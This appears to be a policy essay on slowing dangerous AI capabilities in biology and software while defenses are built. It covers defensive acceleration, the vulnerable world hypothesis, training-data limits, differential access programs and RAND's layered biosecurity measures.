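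Equipment that cleans indoor air is more likely to find buyers than a vaccine for a rare virus, because it is useful every year. Filters might reduce sick leave at a workplace each winter and absences at a school. Governments could add air-quality standards to building codes, so that owners pay gradually as they build or renovate, and could buy respirators for essential workers directly. Respirators need public money most, because they are less useful between emergencies and easy to cut from a budget.

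## Should dangerous capabilities be held back while defenses are built?

Air filters, vaccine trials and replacements for old firewalls take years to organize, while open-weight models have recently caught up with the most advanced models in months. Defenders can try to build faster. Governments and AI companies can also delay the dangerous capabilities or let defenders use them first.

### Building the defenses sooner

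In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down technologies that threaten humanity and speeding up those that protect it. He thought people could seldom stop a useful technology permanently but could often influence the order in which technologies arrive. On this view, it matters a great deal whether most buildings get good air filters before or after it becomes easy to engineer a virus.

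Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took up the protective half of this idea in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. His program, defensive acceleration, favors technologies that make defense easier without giving a central authority control over everyone. A company can check its code before release, and a school can filter its air, without getting others to agree. But in a 2025 sequel, Buterin wrote that if legal liability for AI harms proved too weak, he would favor having a way to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

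### Two opposed balances

The Course Correct sees merit in this program but objects to "naive defensive acceleration", its term for the belief that safety is mainly a matter of inventing more protective technology. The essay makes its case with invented countries. Countryland wants half the territory of mountainous Nationplace, but would have to spend $3 on attack for every $1 Nationplace spent on defense, a balance that favors defense. However, Nationplace has built its army for attack, and Countryland is exposed. If Nationplace attacked, Countryland would have to spend $6 on defense for every $1 Nationplace spent on attack, a balance that favors offense.

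Multiplying the two gives what the essay calls the compound balance:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

Countryland is bad at attacking and even worse at defending. The result is below one, so the essay concludes that the conflict overall favors attack and that both countries have a reason to strike first.

The two ratios aren't enough to support the conclusion about both countries. Suppose an attack by Countryland would cost $12 billion and defending against it would cost $4 billion, while an attack by Nationplace would cost $1 billion and defending against it would cost $6 billion. The ratios are still 3:1 and 1:6, but Countryland can now defend itself for half of what attacking would cost. The compound balance compares the product of the two attack costs with the product of the two defense costs. It can indicate that a pair of rivals is unstable, but not which of them would attack. The essay leaves that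 to game theory and context.

Its next example doesn't depend on this calculation. Countryland spends billions on walls along its borders, which improves its balance against Nationplace from 1:6 to 1:1 and the compound balance from 1:2 to 3:1. However, a third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon, which it had never used because the disease would have spread back across the border. The walls now protect Stateground from its own weapon, so Countryland is much less safe from Stateground than before, with a balance of, say, 1:50.

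Biological defenses could make a government more willing to use contagious weapons if its rivals lack the same protection. Governments have avoided these weapons partly because they can't control them. A government that had vaccinated its own people and filtered the air in its own cities would have less to fear from an outbreak it started. An attack would achieve much less if the victims had the same defenses, which is a reason to share them widely, including with rivals.

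The argument applies much less to lone attackers, as The Course Correct accepts in the case of bioterrorism, because there is only one balance to consider. But a lone attacker can look for an easier target. If banks become too hard to break into, a thief may try hospitals, and someone who wants to start a pandemic can begin in the country with the fewest filters. Speeding up defense is therefore a sound response to individuals if it also reaches the weakest targets. Against states, it also needs diplomacy. The essay suggests that Countryland might have done better to ally with Stateground.

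### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if defense failed. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Every ball so far has been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but a future one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In his main example, physics turned out differently and anyone can make a nuclear weapon from everyday materials, so somebody among billions of people would use one.

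Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic" condition. By this he means that governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, that countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and that people have a very wide range of motives. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true. If it is, the most general remedies he sees are policing that can prevent nearly any individual's attack and global governance strong enough to restrain states. He imagines everyone wearing a device that constantly monitors them, and he acknowledges that such a system could make a tyranny permanent.

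Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity*, an opinion essay from December 2026, proposes a narrower version for biology. It argues that people can't make the body as secure as code might become, so they must also stop anyone from making the worst weapons. The essay would have governments monitor all laboratory machines capable of advanced DNA synthesis, and have the United States and the large AI companies use AI to watch every biology laboratory in the world without relying on China. It is hard to see how such a system could watch laboratories in countries that refused to take part. Watching them secretly might also look like preparation for an attack.

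Software fits Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis poorly, because cyberattacks rarely kill people and the owners of the affected systems can usually repair the damage. An engineered pandemic fits much better. But a "black ball" is a technology that the world's ordinary defenses can't withstand, and those defenses can improve. For example, filters and respirators could become common enough to make airborne outbreaks die out. Defensive acceleration is partly an attempt to avoid ever needing the surveillance Bostrom describes, though it may not succeed for every disease.

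### Do limits on models and data last?

A less drastic option is to withhold particular models or data from general release. Developers of open-weight models have to decide this before they release them. RAND tested several such models and found that their capabilities were comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Some researchers are working on tamper-resistant safeguards, but Steph Guerra, who led the tests, doubts that anyone can be sure they will succeed.

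An American developer that withholds its weights can't stop a foreign competitor from releasing a similar model. Open-weight models from China already come close to what frontier models could do a few months earlier. If only some companies hold back a dangerous capability, they therefore delay its spread by roughly their lead over the others. A longer delay would require agreement among all developers near the frontier, including those in China.

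Limits on training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and nobody can extract knowledge that the model never had. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) compares proposals for reducing biological risk by how feasible and effective they were likely to be. Five of its twelve top-ranked measures involve removing information from models or making models unlearn it. These rankings are projections, so they don't show how well the measures work.

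In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of small language models. The models remained hard to retrain for harmful purposes, even with 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it along with a question, and an AI agent that can search the internet might find that information itself.

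Genetic models may be easier to retrain. The developers of Evo 2, which helped design the phages described earlier, left viruses that infect people out of its training data. *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on such viruses restored some of the missing ability, though the model's predictions remained weak. Leaving out public data therefore protects best against people who lack the skill to find it and retrain the model.

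A limit on access to data will probably last longer when the data are new and expensive to produce. Once a genome is public, anyone may have a copy, but a laboratory can still decide who sees the results of an experiment it hasn't published. Guerra points to human genome research, where managed access already protects people's privacy without stopping legitimate work. In 2025, the US National Academies recommended that the government continuously monitor which biological datasets are available and how good they are, as part of an "if-then" plan. Officials would decide in advance what to do if data that could enable a dangerous capability appeared, instead of restricting research on speculation.

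Software has no equivalent. A model learns to find flaws from ordinary code, and repairing a program takes largely the same skill as attacking it. Removing that knowledge would make the model useless to defenders as well.

### The price of restriction

Restrictions on biological capabilities also hinder some people who are working on defenses. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bound to 14 targets, an early step in making some drugs. Axios reports that the company doesn't make protein design and other research biology capabilities generally available in its most capable model. A vaccine team without special permission has to use something weaker. The company's filters can also block legitimate work that resembles weapons research. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists more efficient mRNA design among the main civilian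 benefits of AI in biology, so holding back these tools could also delay new vaccines.

Researchers in poorer countries are likely to wait longest for access. A company in California can check a well-known American university more easily than it can check a small laboratory in Congo, even though the laboratory may be much closer to the next Ebola outbreak. Open-weight models avoid this problem because an organization can run them without anyone's permission. RAND considers them central to open research for that reason, despite the risks.

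Restriction also gives a few companies and governments the power to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist or defender. They may favor large customers or their own allies, and outsiders have trouble checking their claims. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) notes that limited access made it difficult to verify whether Claude Mythos Preview was as great an advance as Anthropic claimed. A company has a commercial interest in describing its product as too powerful to release, though the claim may still be true.

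Whether a delay is worth these costs depends on what defenders can do in the meantime. If a restriction delays attackers by *a* months and defenders by *d* months, the defenders' lead grows by:

a − d

Withholding a model from everyone for a year delays attackers' and defenders' access equally, so it gives neither a head start. In software, most of that year is wasted because defenders need the model to find the flaws. In Landolt and colleagues' simulation, withholding a model from both sides didn't help. In biology, defenders can use the year to install filters, store respirators and prepare vaccine trials, none of which requires the withheld model. A delay for everyone is therefore much easier to justify in biology, but only if someone pays for this work. Otherwise, the delay leaves defenders no better prepared and deprives scientists of a useful tool.

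### Defenders first

Differential access tries to keep *d* close to zero by giving vetted defenders a capability while withholding it from everyone else. Shaun Ee and colleagues set out the idea for cybersecurity in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), recommending that developers actively promote low-risk tools, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few. To choose among these approaches, a developer rates the model's skill in each area of cybersecurity from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-resourced state's) and uses the highest score.

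Under managed access, different users of the same model could do different things. A major operating-system developer might get the full model with minimal safeguards. A smaller vetted security firm could use it to show that a flaw is real, but not to plan an attack on a named target. The public would get a version that refused requests with obvious uses in an attack.

If a model is too dangerous to share even with trusted companies, its owner could run it for them. For example, the owner could simulate a hostile state's attack on a power company and report the weaknesses to the company. This limits who has access to the model, but the power company has to let an outsider into sensitive systems, and the organizations that most need the service might not be able to afford it.

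Ee and colleagues also warn against too much caution. If defenders can't use a capability that a rival state has built or stolen, they face what the report calls an "offensive overhang", in which only attackers have the newest tools. Sharing a capability is also risky, because every defender with special access becomes a target for people who want to steal the capability.

The largest trial of this strategy has been in software. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that the 2025 report suggested coalitions with organizations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became partners in Project Glasswing. OpenAI runs a broader program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives qualifying defenders different levels of access. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from IAPS, which also published the 2025 report, says these programs benefit many people because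 the partners' products are widely used. But it finds that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure are less involved, and notes that companies can't see classified intelligence on where attacks are most likely.

Ee and Kraprayoon also argue that a small hospital or water utility can do little with a powerful model and some free credits. They want governments to decide which organizations to protect first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install them. One American program is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, with a simulated hospital to test them in. This part of the proposal deserves more attention than who gets the newest model. Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but maintainers had patched only about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Ee and Kraprayoon also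 assume that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months. Epoch AI estimates about four, so defenders may have less time to install such tools than Ee and Kraprayoon expect.

Holding back dangerous capabilities while defenses are built has a much shorter record in biology than in software. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense gives vetted users a specialized model, but nobody has published a measurement of how much time it saves them. A head start of a few months also helps less in biology, because vaccines need clinical trials.

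Vetting is also harder in biology, because a biologist can't prove good intentions the way a software company can prove that it owns the program it wants to test. The scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters worked in an Army biodefense laboratory, so he would probably have passed any check of his credentials. Differential access in biology therefore makes most sense for projects with a narrow defensive purpose, such as designing a vaccine against a known virus family, because a supervisor can see whether the requests fit the work.

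### RAND's nine measures

No one of these strategies covers every attacker. In August 2026 RAND published a plan that combines nine measures against biological attacks, aimed at events at least ten times as large as COVID-19. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that RAND's researchers traced the path from an attacker's first idea to a finished weapon and asked how each measure would hinder different kinds of attacker. The table groups the measures as RAND does and lists their likely effects.

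| Purpose | Measures | Individual with few resources | State program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Can stop the attempt | Little effect, since a state can build or steal its own tools |
| Screen materials and the people who buy them | 1 | Can stop the attempt | Little effect, since a state can make its own materials |
| Monitor AI use and share warning signs | 2 | Can reveal a plot in time to stop it | Raises the risk of exposure |
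| Provide early warning, trace attacks and respond quickly | 3 | Limits the harm, but deters only people who fear failure or capture | Can deter an attack by raising its cost and reducing its benefit |

The two measures that detect misuse matter because an attacker can spread his activity across several AI models and suppliers, leaving too little evidence with any one of them to raise an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that one customer in a million is planning an attack, and that each of four warning signs is 20 times as common among attackers as among honest customers. One sign raises the chance that a customer is an attacker to about one in 50,000, too low to justify an investigation. If the signs are independent, all four together raise it to about 14%.

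The signs are unlikely to be independent, because a vaccine researcher may also use several models and order from several suppliers. Companies would also have to recognize the same customer under different names and be willing to share private records. A centralized system could link these records, but it would be a modest step toward the surveillance Bostrom describes, so it would need limits on who can search it and why. It also wouldn't detect someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer until he tries to buy materials.

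RAND hopes to deter states by convincing them that an attack would fail or that the victim would trace it. American policy now takes the same approach. *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026) describes a March speech in which Kadlec, a senior Pentagon official, said that anyone who used biological weapons "will regret their choice". The plan combines the threat of retaliation with faster detection and medical treatment, so that an attack would achieve less.

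Deterrence of this kind might prevent a government from using a weapon but won't necessarily stop it from building one. The Soviet Union kept an enormous program despite a treaty banning it. A threat to retaliate also depends on identifying the attacker, and a genetic match to one laboratory's methods would be weak grounds for a war. The Course Correct expresses doubt that defensive technology will deter much at all. That doubt is fair for a government that feels cornered, but it seems too pessimistic for one that wants a particular military result, since such a government has little reason to release a disease that its enemy can quickly contain.

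### Where the strategies conflict

The sharpest conflict is over openness. Releasing a model's weights gives a small hospital or a laboratory in a poor country a tool that nobody can take away, but it also ends defenders' lead over every attacker who can run the model. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests a sensible compromise for software. Once freely available models match a withheld one, the developer may do better to promote access as widely as it can, because holding the model back longer would do little to slow attackers and would leave defenders with worse tools. Under this rule, developers would start with restriction and differential access, then move to wide distribution within months.

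The rule works less well in biology. When a dangerous software skill becomes common, defenders can use it to find and patch the flaws it exposes. But wider access to the ability to design a more dangerous virus doesn't give anyone filtered air or a tested vaccine. Restrictions on that ability should ideally last until those protections exist, which may take years, but companies acting alone can probably delay its spread only for months.

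Governments can reduce this conflict by keeping restrictions narrow and sharing defenses freely. Few people need a model that can redesign a pathogen, so keeping the data that would teach it that skill in approved laboratories would harm almost nobody. Air filters, respirators and vaccines against known viruses give an attacker very little help, so there is no similar reason to restrict them. Detection and screening tools fall in between, because an attacker might use them to learn what they miss. Their developers can let hospitals and DNA suppliers use the tools while keeping private how they work.
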